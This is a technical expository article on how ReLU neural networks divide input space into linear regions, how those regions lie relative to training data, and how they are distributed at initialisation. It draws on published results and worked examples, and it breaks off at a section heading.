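# How ReLU networks extrapolate: linear regions near the training data and behaviour away from it

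## How a ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network whose hidden units apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), to a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. The graph of ReLU has two straight pieces, so the network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes one affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are right, or nearly right, on a finite set of examples. Its outputs elsewhere depend on how the regions are arranged around those examples and on the affine function for each region. Extrapolation is the use of the network on inputs away from the examples.

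ReLU is the most common choice for the nonlinear step in a neural network. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz et al., 2023), a survey of the geometry of these networks, traces the function to a paper from 2000 and its first use in neural networks to 2010. Earlier networks mostly used S-shaped functions, which level off for very large positive or negative inputs. ReLU is flat for negative inputs but keeps growing for positive ones.

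### Units, layers and activation patterns

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and applies ReLU to the total, which is called the pre-activation. The unit is on when its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. Units that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. All layers before the last are hidden layers. The last layer usually applies weights and biases without ReLU. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in a layer. Training changes the weights and biases, usually by gradient descent, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones.

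The activation pattern at an input is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off. Once the pattern is known, the nonlinearity disappears from the calculation, because ReLU passes the pre-activation of an "on" unit unchanged and replaces that of an "off" unit by zero. For a network with two hidden layers, let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the matrices of weights and c₁, c₂ and c₃ the vectors of biases. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then

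f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + c₁) + c₂) + c₃,

and multiplying out gives f(x) = Ax + b with

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and b = W₃D₂W₂D₁c₁ + W₃D₂c₂ + c₃.

The matrix A holds the partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, so differentiating the network at a given input recovers the affine map there (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020, *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*).

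This map holds for every input x with the same activation pattern. To have that pattern, x must satisfy one linear inequality for each first-layer unit, which confines it to one side of a flat boundary. With the first-layer pattern fixed, the pre-activation of each second-layer unit is also an affine function of x, so that unit adds another linear inequality, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex polyhedron, which contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Many papers call this a "polytope", though stricter authors reserve that word for bounded polyhedra. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove convexity for every piecewise linear activation function, not only for ReLU.

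Some patterns do not occur for any input. Sattelberg and colleagues describe a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden units, ReLU(x + y + 1) and ReLU(x + y). The second unit cannot be on while the first is off, so only three of the four on/off patterns occur, and two parallel lines divide the plane into three regions.

### An example with three breakpoints

The function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

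is a network with one input and one hidden layer of three units. Its units switch on at x = 0, x = 1 and x = 2. With a single input, such a switching point is called a breakpoint. Between breakpoints the pattern is constant, and adding up the units that are on gives the output.

| Inputs | Units on | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | first | x | 1 |
| 1 < x < 2 | first and second | x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x | −1 |
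| x > 2 | all three | (2 − x) + (x − 2) = 0 | 0 |

The graph is a tent of height 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, and it is flat at 0 everywhere else. The two sloped pieces are bounded, and the two flat pieces extend to infinity. The output is 0 to the left of the tent because every unit is off. To the right of it, all three units are on and their outputs grow with x, but with weights 1, −2 and 1 they sum to 0. At x = 100, for example, the units output 100, 99 and 98, so the network outputs 100 − 198 + 98 = 0.

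This function has either four linear regions or three, depending on the definition. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the function is linear (in the loose sense that allows a constant). The two flat pieces compute the same function but do not touch, so they count as separate regions under this definition, which gives four. Some authors do not require the set to be connected and would count three. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions in use, no two equivalent, and traces small errors in published work to confusion between them. It gives an example of a network with six hidden units that has seven activation patterns but only three connected linear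 regions.

A network can have fewer linear regions than activation patterns because neighbouring patterns sometimes give the same affine map. Hanin and Rolnick give the example of a layer whose units are all off. Units in earlier layers can then switch without changing the output, so many patterns merge into one linear region, which need not be convex. They show that for almost all choices of weights, most patterns give different maps, so the number of linear regions is close to the number of patterns.

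### Straight boundaries and bent ones

A region boundary is the set of inputs at which some hidden unit switches between on and off. For a first-layer unit with weights w and bias c, this set is the hyperplane w·x + c = 0, which is flat and has one dimension fewer than the input space. It is a point when the input space is a line, a line when the input space is a plane, and a plane when the input space is three-dimensional.

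A second-layer unit switches on or off where a weighted sum of first-layer outputs, plus a bias, crosses zero. Within any one region of the first layer, those outputs are affine in x, so the unit's boundary there is a piece of a hyperplane. Where that boundary meets a first-layer boundary, one of the outputs changes between zero and a nonzero affine function. The second-layer boundary then continues at a different angle, which is why it is called a bent hyperplane.

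A network from the survey by Huchette and colleagues allows a check by hand. Its two first-layer units have pre-activations

p = 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 1.5 and q = −0.9x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 5,

and one of its second-layer units has pre-activation 0.4 ReLU(p) − 3.1 ReLU(q) + 4. Where q is positive and p is not, this expression is zero on the line 2.79x₁ + 2.17x₂ = 11.5. Where both are positive, it is zero on the line 3.71x₁ + 1.41x₂ = 10.9. The two lines meet exactly where p = 0, so the boundary is unbroken but has a corner there. Where q is negative the expression is at least 4, and the unit has no boundary in that part of the plane.

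A boundary that bends can take shapes that a hyperplane cannot. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, three first-layer units and one second-layer unit. The boundaries of the first-layer units are three lines that divide the plane into seven regions, a triangle and six others around it. Inside the triangle all three first-layer units are off, so the second-layer unit's pre-activation is constant there and its boundary cannot pass through the triangle. The boundary forms a closed ring of six segments around the triangle, with a corner wherever it crosses one of the lines. It cuts each of the six outer regions in two, which brings the total to thirteen.

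A bent hyperplane can also cross itself or fall into disconnected parts. In rare cases it fills an entire region of the input space. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness of ReLU neural networks*, give an example in which the two first-layer units switch along the coordinate axes and the second-layer unit has no bias. Both first-layer units are off in one quadrant, so the second-layer pre-activation is zero throughout that quadrant, and the bent hyperplane includes all of it. Such cases require exact equalities among the weights, and a slight change to the biases removes them.

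### The largest possible number of regions

For one hidden layer the maximum is a classical result about hyperplanes. With n units and d inputs it is

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j objects from n. Three units in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. For a fixed number of inputs the maximum grows like a power of n.

Depth can produce far more linear regions. Compressing the tent horizontally by a factor of two gives the function m that Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, calls the mirror map. It rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. Suppose m is applied to its own output. As x moves from 0 to 1/2, m(x) rises from 0 to 1, so m(m(x)) traces a complete tent. As x moves from 1/2 to 1, m(x) falls back to 0 and m(m(x)) traces a second tent. Each further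 application of m doubles the number of tents, so k applications give a sawtooth with 2ᵏ sloping pieces on the unit interval.

Telgarsky's network for this sawtooth has 2k layers of two units each, so 40 units are enough for 1,024 pieces. A network with a single hidden layer would need more than a thousand units, because each unit adds at most one breakpoint. The deep network needs fewer because, as Telgarsky proves, adding a function with r pieces to one with s pieces gives at most r + s pieces, while feeding one into the other can give as many as r × s.

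Montúfar and colleagues published a related construction for networks with many inputs in 2014, the year before Telgarsky's paper, and described it as folding. A layer can map several parts of the input space onto the same set of outputs, as folding a sheet of paper brings several parts of it together. Whatever the later layers compute from those outputs is then repeated in each of those parts. Montúfar and colleagues also show that a network of any architecture with N hidden units has at most 2^N linear regions, because the units have at most 2^N activation patterns. The limit is lower along a straight line, where Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that the number of pieces is at most the product of the hidden layers' widths, each increased by one. For three layers of 64 units, that limit is 65³ = 274,625 pieces.

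### The number of regions in practice

Real networks have far fewer regions than these maximums, as Qi and colleagues found when they counted the pieces along random lines through the input space of trained networks. They also counted every region inside a square of the input space for networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. These networks had about 1,151 regions before training. After 10,000 passes through a training set with random labels, they had about 3,900 if the set held 500 examples and about 70 if it held 10,000. The maximum was the same in every case because the architecture did not change.

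The sawtooth depends on a precise arrangement of weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network, and most of the teeth vanished. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that large region counts are not confined to isolated settings of the weights, since every network keeps at least as many regions under a small enough disturbance. Both statements are true, because the disturbance may have to be very small. In a random network, the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units.

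The teeth also require steep slopes. The k-fold sawtooth climbs with slope 2ᵏ, and *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that the size of the weights, by the paper's own measure, must grow exponentially with the number of times the teeth are doubled. Depth therefore loses its advantage for this function when networks are compared by the size of their weights instead of their number of units. The maximum number of regions describes what an architecture can represent under special settings, and is a poor guide to what training produces.

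### From counting regions to region density

Even an exact count of the regions would be of little use for extrapolation, because it doesn't show where the regions are. Replacing x with x − 1000 in the three-breakpoint example still gives four regions, but it moves the tent to between 1000 and 1002, so the function is constant over training data between 0 and 2. Sattelberg and colleagues note that regions may lie wholly outside the range of the data, or inside it but be so small that they contain no examples.

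In a network with one hidden layer, the number of activation patterns depends only on the number of units and inputs, except in special cases such as parallel or duplicate hyperplanes. Training can therefore move every boundary without changing the number of regions. Gaines and Bi trained networks with four inputs and 16 hidden units on freshly generated data and found 2,517 regions every time, the maximum possible for a network of that size. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, even for one hidden layer, no method can count the regions exactly in time polynomial in the size of the network unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

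Region density shows where linear regions are concentrated, which the total count does not. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick take a bounded set of inputs, measure the boundary inside it, and divide by the volume of the set. With one input, this is the number of breakpoints per unit of length, and with two inputs it is the length of boundary per unit of area. In the tent example, the density is 3/4 on the interval from −1 to 3 and zero on the interval from 10 to 14. The set can be a small neighbourhood of a training example, a gap between two examples, or a patch far from all of them, so we can compare the density in these places. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) average a version of this density over the data distribution, after adding a little noise to the biases so that the result does not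 depend on the exact position of any one boundary.

Hanin and Rolnick give a formula for the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. It divides the absolute value of each unit's pre-activation by the length of that pre-activation's gradient with respect to the input, then takes the smallest result. In the tent example, every gradient has length 1. At x = 0.3 the pre-activations are 0.3, −0.7 and −1.7, so the nearest breakpoint is 0.3 away. At x = 50 the nearest breakpoint is 48 away. Within that distance of the input, the affine map at the input matches the network exactly.

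Like the region count, the density of boundaries does not distinguish small changes in slope from large ones. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which many neighbouring regions of trained networks had nearly the same affine function, so the number of regions overstated how nonlinear the networks were. Sattelberg and colleagues likewise found that they could group a trained network's affine maps into clusters and keep much of its accuracy. Boundary density shows where a network's slope can change, but the size of the change must be measured separately.

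### Bounded and unbounded regions

A region is bounded if it fits inside some ball of finite radius; otherwise it is unbounded and extends to infinity in at least one direction. In the drawing by Gaines and Bi, the three lines alone form one bounded region, the triangle, and six unbounded ones. The ring of the fourth unit cuts a bounded piece from each unbounded region, leaving seven bounded regions and six unbounded ones. Every ReLU network has at least one unbounded region, since finitely many bounded regions cannot fill the input space.

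Unbounded regions can contain training data. Gaines and Bi examined networks trained to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and one trained to predict Californian house prices. For the two image tasks, they analysed only the last layers, taking a hidden representation of five or ten dimensions as the input. In both classifiers, regions that held training examples were unbounded more often than regions in general. In the house-price network, they were unbounded less often. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier may concentrate its boundaries between the classes and leave many examples in the outer regions, whereas a regression network needs boundaries where the data are to fit their values. The evidence for a general rule is limited, because they examined one network of each kind per dataset and stopped the search after eight million regions for the photographs and the house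 prices.

An input far from the data usually lies in an unbounded region, and a straight path outward crosses finitely many boundaries before staying in one such region. Extrapolation therefore depends on where the boundaries lie relative to the training data and on what the network computes where there are none, whether in a gap between examples or beyond the last boundary. The locations of the boundaries do not determine the function the network computes. In the three-breakpoint example, changing the final weight from 1 to 1.5 leaves the breakpoints at 0, 1 and 2 and does not affect any values up to x = 2. To the right of 2, however, the function becomes 0.5x − 1 instead of 0, and at x = 100 it equals 49.

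## What it means for an input to be away from the training data

An input can be away from the training data in at least four senses, and the same input is often away in some senses but not in others. Let x₁, …, x_N be the training inputs.

- An input x is outside the convex hull if it is not a weighted average of training inputs. In other words, no weights λ₁, …, λ_N that are all at least 0 and add up to 1 give x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_Nx_N.
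- An input is off the data manifold if its distance from the lower-dimensional surface around which the data gather is greater than the data's own scatter about that surface.
- An input is in a low-density gap if it lies inside the hull but the training distribution puts far less probability near it than near a typical example.
- An input is far away in norm if its distance from the origin, ‖x‖, is many times the largest ‖xᵢ‖. This notion is most useful when the data surround the origin or lie close to it.

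When the input is a single number, the hull is the interval from the smallest training input to the largest. For example, in *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) train a network on samples of x² for x between −1 and 4, so inputs below −1 or above 4 are outside the hull. When the input consists of several numbers, the hull is a convex polyhedron with some of the training points at its corners.

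An input with a much larger norm than any training example is also outside the convex hull of the training data, because a weighted average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them. However, an input outside the hull does not always have such a large norm, since it can be just outside the hull and close to a training example.

### Four test cases

| Input | Outside the hull | Off the manifold | In a low-density gap | Far away in norm |
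|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a ring of data points | no | yes | yes | no |
| Pixel average of two training digits | no | usually | usually | no |
| Training digit multiplied by ten | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary test image | yes | no | no | no |

Suppose the ring consists of twelve training points, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The centre is their average, so it is inside the hull, and its norm is zero, but it is at distance 1 from every training point. A new point on the circle, halfway between two neighbouring training points, is only 0.26 from both, yet it is outside the hull. The hull is a twelve-sided polygon, and the circle extends up to 0.034 beyond each side.

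The pixel average of two training images is inside the convex hull by definition. If one image shows a 3 and the other a 7, the average shows both digits superimposed at half brightness, which the training distribution almost never produces. The word "usually" appears in the table because two similar drawings of the same digit can average to an acceptable digit.

Multiplying a digit image by ten keeps its shape but makes its bright pixels brighter than any pixel in the training set. No weighted average of training images can have pixels that bright, so the scaled image lies outside the convex hull of the training set, not in a gap inside it.

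An ordinary test image can lie outside the convex hull of the training set even though it comes from the same distribution as the training images and resembles them in every respect that matters for the task. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, tested this on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs described by 3,072 numbers. An input is outside the hull exactly when some hyperplane separates it from all the training points, and Yousefzadeh found such a hyperplane for every test image in both datasets.

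### Why new samples fall outside the hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as prediction outside it. It argues that, for any dataset of realistic size, new inputs almost always fall outside the hull once the data have more than about 100 dimensions, so current networks almost always extrapolate by this definition. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition and made a similar remark about data with high intrinsic dimension (the number of variables needed to describe the data).

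Balestriero and colleagues open with a theorem about N examples spread uniformly over a d-dimensional ball. They state that, as d grows, the probability that a new sample falls inside the hull of the examples tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. This threshold is too low. The 1988 result they cite is about a different event, in which none of the N examples lies in the hull of the others. Just one example inside the hull of the rest prevents that event, and any of the N examples could be the one. A typical new sample falls inside the hull only when N is much larger.

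*Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves the thresholds for a new sample. To leading order, they are d^(d/2) examples for the uniform ball and e^(d/2) for a Gaussian distribution. These are limits for large d, but at d = 100 they suggest about 10¹⁰⁰ examples for the ball and 5 × 10²¹ for the Gaussian, compared with 10¹³ from the formula of Balestriero and colleagues. The correction therefore strengthens their conclusion. The exact growth depends on the shape of the distribution. For points spread over a cube, *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) cites a proof that exponentially many examples are enough.

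The Gaussian threshold follows from a short calculation. A typical new sample x lies about √d from the centre. If every training point is on the centre's side of the hyperplane that passes through x perpendicular to the line from the centre to x, then x is outside the hull. Each training point lands on the far side with probability roughly e^(−d/2), so with far fewer than e^(d/2) training points, the far side is almost certainly empty and x is outside the hull.

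The number of examples needed for a new sample to be likely to fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. This dimension can be large even if the data lie on a curve, so the fact that images do not fill the space of all possible pixel values does not by itself keep the number small. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with simulated data. When the data lay on a one-dimensional curve that wound through all d dimensions, the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with d. When the data came from a Gaussian confined to a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding further dimensions around it made no difference. Ruis (2021) reproduced the simulations in a blog post and found that, for Gaussian data, a new sample has an even chance of falling inside the hull with about 10 examples in two dimensions, but with more than 250 in seven.

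Balestriero and colleagues varied the dimension of real images by cropping them to a central patch or shrinking them. On MNIST, CIFAR and the much larger photograph collection ImageNet, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially with the number of pixel values and became negligible well before the images reached full size.

They also examined the 512 numbers that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes just before its output, using a version trained on ImageNet. With ten of these coordinates picked at random, between 90% and 95% of test images were inside the hull, depending on the dataset. With thirty, the figures were 14% for MNIST, 1% for ImageNet and 0% for CIFAR. An input inside the hull stays inside when coordinates are dropped, because it is still the same weighted average of training inputs in the coordinates that remain. The shares for all 512 coordinates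 can therefore be no higher than those for thirty.

Good classifiers label most of these test images correctly. If almost every test image is outside the hull, we cannot use this to distinguish the images a network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a network generalises, and that a useful notion of extrapolation needs a different geometric definition.

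### Is the hull in pixel space the right test?

CIFAR-10 test images are moderately far outside the hull of the training images, though much closer to it than random points would be. Yousefzadeh measured the distance from each test image to the closest weighted average of training images. The largest distance was about 3,500, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter. By comparison, two training images were 4,838 apart on average, and the closest pair was 701 apart.

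Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point in the convex hull of the training images. A trained classifier's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. They take this as evidence that the distance to the hull is meaningful, since the difference between an image and its replacement contains features needed to recognise the object. The result also shows that hull membership is a poor guide to difficulty, because moving the images into the hull made them harder to classify. The replacements are blends of training images, often too vague for a person to recognise, so they are probably off the data manifold.

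A more serious objection is that pixels are the wrong coordinates. According to Manning's textbook chapter *Fundamentals of machine learning*, networks generalise because real data concentrate on low-dimensional manifolds, where a smooth function can interpolate between known examples. The ring shows how the result of the hull test depends on the coordinates. Every new point on the circle is outside the hull of the twelve training points in the plane, but if we describe each point by its angle, nearly all new points lie between two training angles.

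Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) looked for such coordinates in classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it, on the 128 outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer. He then fed the reconstructions back into the classifier to see how much information the compression had lost. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In these compressed coordinates, most test images were inside the hull of the training images.

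Earlier work contains two replies to this kind of argument. Yousefzadeh found that every CIFAR-10 test image was outside the hull even when the images were represented by the 64 numbers just before a trained classifier's output, and saw no sign of a manifold on which the task becomes interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight dimensionality-reduction methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every corner is outside the hull of the others, but many appeared to be inside it in the two-dimensional pictures.

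Neither reply refutes Bonnasse-Gahot. The 64-number descriptions can lie on a curved surface, as the ring does in the plane, and he checked that his compression kept what the classifier needed. But the replies show that hull membership depends on the choice of coordinates, because a nonlinear change of coordinates can alter it, although an affine change preserves it. The boundaries and affine maps of a ReLU network are defined in its input coordinates, so a compressed description may explain the network's accuracy without showing where its linear regions are.

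Bonnasse-Gahot also compared being inside the hull with distance to the nearest training example. He used sixteen compressed coordinates, for which about half the test images were inside the hull. Distance better predicted whether the classifier was right. Images far from any training example were more often misclassified even inside the hull, while images just outside it but near an example were usually classified correctly. The pattern held for most combinations of dataset, network and distance measure, with exceptions among the weakest CIFAR-10 networks.

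Distance in raw pixels has its own weaknesses. Yousefzadeh notes that moving a cat across a photograph, or changing the background, can shift the image a long way in pixel space. A blend of two unrelated photographs can also be closer to the training data than a real photograph is. The average of two typical CIFAR-10 training images is about 2,400 from each of them, while the most distant test image is at least 3,500 from every training image.

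*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) compares inputs by their tangent features, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. It predicts failure when a test input has tangent features in directions that the training data do not fill. A network trained on handwritten digits reached fairly high accuracy on printed versions of seven digits and did poorly on the other three. Accuracy was higher where the tangent features of printed and handwritten digits were more alike. This is a correlation, but tangent features reveal a difference that neither the hull nor the norm would.

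### Extrapolation error outside the training support

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation without the hull. Let g be the function to be learned, f the trained network and 𝒳 the set of inputs of interest. Let 𝒟 be the training support, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. For a loss ℓ and a distribution P over the inputs in 𝒳 but not in 𝒟, the extrapolation error is

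E_{x∼P}[ℓ(f(x), g(x))],

the average loss on inputs drawn from P. An ordinary test image is in the support, so it does not count as extrapolation. The centre of the ring does count, if the distribution produces only points on the circle, even though it is inside the hull.

The extrapolation error depends on the choice of P. Suppose the model is the tent network from the earlier example and the true function is the variant that equals 0.5x − 1 instead of 0 above x = 2. If the training support is the interval from 0 to 2, no amount of training data can distinguish the two. With squared loss, the extrapolation error is 1/3 if P is uniform between 2 and 4, and about 833 if P is uniform between 2 and 102. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) proves more generally that minimising the error on a bounded window of data cannot determine how the function continues beyond it. The continuation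 has to come from assumptions built into the model, its features or its training.

The support can also be much larger than the region where examples are common. Adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs makes every input possible, however improbable, so no input is outside the support. In such cases, "away from the training data" has to be defined by density or distance instead.

### Which notion applies to which result

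Each result about ReLU networks uses only some of these notions. Measurements of region boundaries along paths that leave the data concern distance from training examples and from the manifold. Studies of what a network computes between training points concern low-density gaps. The proofs of exact linearity and of growing confidence follow a ray tv as t increases, so they apply to inputs with large norm. The theorem of Xu and colleagues on how soon predictions become linear also follows rays from the origin, so it covers fewer inputs than their definition of extrapolation error and does not apply to the centre of the ring. Experiments on outputs that settle to a constant grade test inputs by how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution, which need not involve a large norm.

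## Where region boundaries lie before training

A ReLU network starts training with random weights and biases, which already divide the input space into linear regions. The boundaries between these regions are usually densest around the origin and thin out with distance. Practitioners usually standardise their data by shifting and rescaling each input variable to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training set. This centres the data on the origin, so even before training, a network can have more boundaries around the data than far from it.

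The exact position of the boundaries depends on how the initial weights and biases are chosen. He initialisation, a standard scheme for ReLU networks, draws each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to the unit. ReLU halves the mean square of a random quantity that is symmetric about zero, and the factor of 2 compensates for this, so signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. Biases start at zero or at random values.

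### The number of breakpoints along a line

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the expected number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the segment's length and the number of hidden units. The same is true of any fixed curve through the input space, and depth affects only the constants.

Their result comes from looking at one unit at a time. Let s(x) be the weighted sum of a unit's inputs before the bias is added. The unit switches when s(x) crosses a threshold, which is minus the bias. Over a short step dx, s changes by about |s′(x)|dx, and the unit switches if its threshold lies in the range that s has just covered. If ρ is the probability density of the threshold, this happens with probability ρ(s(x))|s′(x)|dx. Adding up the steps and the units gives the expected number of switches in an interval I:

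Σ ∫_I E[ρ(s(x)) |s′(x)|] dx, with one term for each unit.

The exact formula also leaves out switches that cannot reach the output because every path to it passes through a unit that is off.

Under a reasonable initialisation, s changes at a moderate rate, so it cannot cross its whole range many times within a bounded interval, and it crosses a typical threshold only a few times. Each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of breakpoints, whichever layer it is in. In the 1,024-piece sawtooth, by contrast, the last units cross their thresholds hundreds of times.

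The number of regions along a line cannot keep growing in proportion to its length, and Hanin and Rolnick note that their bounds become less sharp on longer intervals. They expected the total over an infinite line to be proportional to the number of units. In untrained networks, they found about one region per unit along lines through the origin and a random MNIST image. In *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) prove that the expected number of breakpoints over the whole real line, divided by the number of units, tends to 1 as the layers get wider. With more inputs, the counts are larger but still far from exponential in depth. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick bound the average number of activation patterns by the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension.

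### Where the breakpoints lie

With a single input t, a first-layer unit has pre-activation wt + c and switches on or off at the breakpoint t = −c/w. Suppose w and c are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The line from the origin to the point (w, c) then has a uniformly random angle, and the breakpoint is minus the slope of this line. The breakpoint lies between −1 and 1 with probability 1/2, because the line is within 45° of the w-axis for half of all angles. In general, the breakpoint lies in [−r, r] with probability (2/π) arctan r.

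This is the standard Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + t²)). If the bias has variance A and the weight has variance B, every breakpoint is multiplied by √(A/B), and the density becomes

ρ(t) = √(AB) / (π(A + Bt²)).

For A = B = 1, half of the expected breakpoints lie in [−1, 1], about 94% in [−10, 10] and more than 99% in [−100, 100]. A layer of 64 units has on average 32 breakpoints within 1 of the origin (16 per unit length), 28 at distances between 1 and 10 (about 1.6 per unit length), and 4 farther out.

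The density of breakpoints falls like 1/t² away from the origin. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) emphasises how quickly it drops, while *Knots in random neural networks* (2018) emphasises that its tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's, so heavy that the position of a breakpoint has no mean or variance. Both descriptions fit, because most breakpoints are close to the origin but a few can be very far away. With 64 units, there is an even chance that the outermost breakpoint is more than 59 from the origin.

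Standardisation matters because this density is centred on the origin wherever the data are. Suppose the input is an unstandardised calendar year between 1990 and 2020. With A = B = 1, the chance that a first-layer unit switches in that range is about 2 in a million. A layer of 64 units then almost certainly has no breakpoint among the data, and the network begins as a single affine function on all of them.

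### Depth and the size of the biases

*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) proves that the same density describes later layers, with different values of A and B for each. The formula is exact for the first layer at any width, while for later layers it gives the leading term as width grows with the number of layers fixed.

Once the earlier layers are fixed, the pre-activation of a new unit is Gaussian at every input t. In a wide network its variance is close to A + Bt², the variance of its slope is close to B, and the covariance of the two is close to Bt. The Kac–Rice formula, a standard result on zeros of random functions, gives the density of zeros as the product of two factors:

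- the probability density of the pre-activation at zero, which is 1/√(2π(A + Bt²));
- the average absolute slope, given that the pre-activation is zero, which is √(2/π) × √(AB/(A + Bt²)).

Multiplying them gives ρ(t). The expected number of breakpoints in an interval is the sum, over all layers, of the number of units in the layer times the integral of that layer's ρ over the interval. In this model, a switch leaves the output unchanged only if every unit in some later layer is off, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ for a layer of n units.

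The values of A and B follow from a recursion. Let β be the variance of the biases, and let each later layer have weights of variance γ/n, where n is the width of the layer before it. Then

A₁ = β, B₁ = γ, A_ℓ = β + γA_{ℓ−1}/2, B_ℓ = γB_{ℓ−1}/2.

The halves are there because of ReLU, as in the argument for He initialisation, which corresponds to γ = 2.

Özkan and Hirsch checked the formula on simulated networks with β = γ = 1. They located every breakpoint exactly by solving linear equations, counted the affine pieces between −1 and 1, and averaged the counts over several hundred to 2,000 networks of each kind.

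| Units in each hidden layer | Predicted pieces | Average in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 8.94 |
| 256 | 129 | 129.15 |
| 64, 64 | 54.33 | 53.92 |
| 128, 64 | 86.33 | 86.17 |
| 64, 128 | 75.67 | 74.71 |
| 128, 128, 128 | 137.11 | 136.02 |

The prediction was always off by fewer than two pieces. Two of the networks have the same 192 units in a different order, and the one with the wider first layer has about eleven more pieces near the origin because breakpoints from later layers are more spread out. With β = γ = 1, the interval from −1 to 1 contains half of the first layer's expected breakpoints, a third of the second layer's and 23% of the third layer's.

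How fast the breakpoints spread with depth depends on the weights. Half of a layer's expected breakpoints are within √(A/B) of the origin. With γ = 1, this distance is √(2^ℓ − 1) for layer ℓ, and only 2% of the tenth layer's breakpoints lie between −1 and 1. Under He initialisation with the same bias variance, the distance is √(ℓ/2), and 27% of the tenth layer's breakpoints lie in that interval.

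The distance is also proportional to the standard deviation of the biases. Dividing the bias variance by 100 brings the breakpoints ten times closer to the origin, in distribution, without changing their expected number. At zero bias they merge at the origin. Hanin and Rolnick gave their biases a variance of 10⁻⁶ to prevent this collapse. With 784 inputs and He weights, half of the first-layer breakpoints on a line through the origin lie within √(10⁻⁶ × 784/2) ≈ 0.02 of the origin. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical MNIST digit is about 9 from the origin. Most of the regions they counted before training were therefore near a blank image rather than the digits.

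### More than one input

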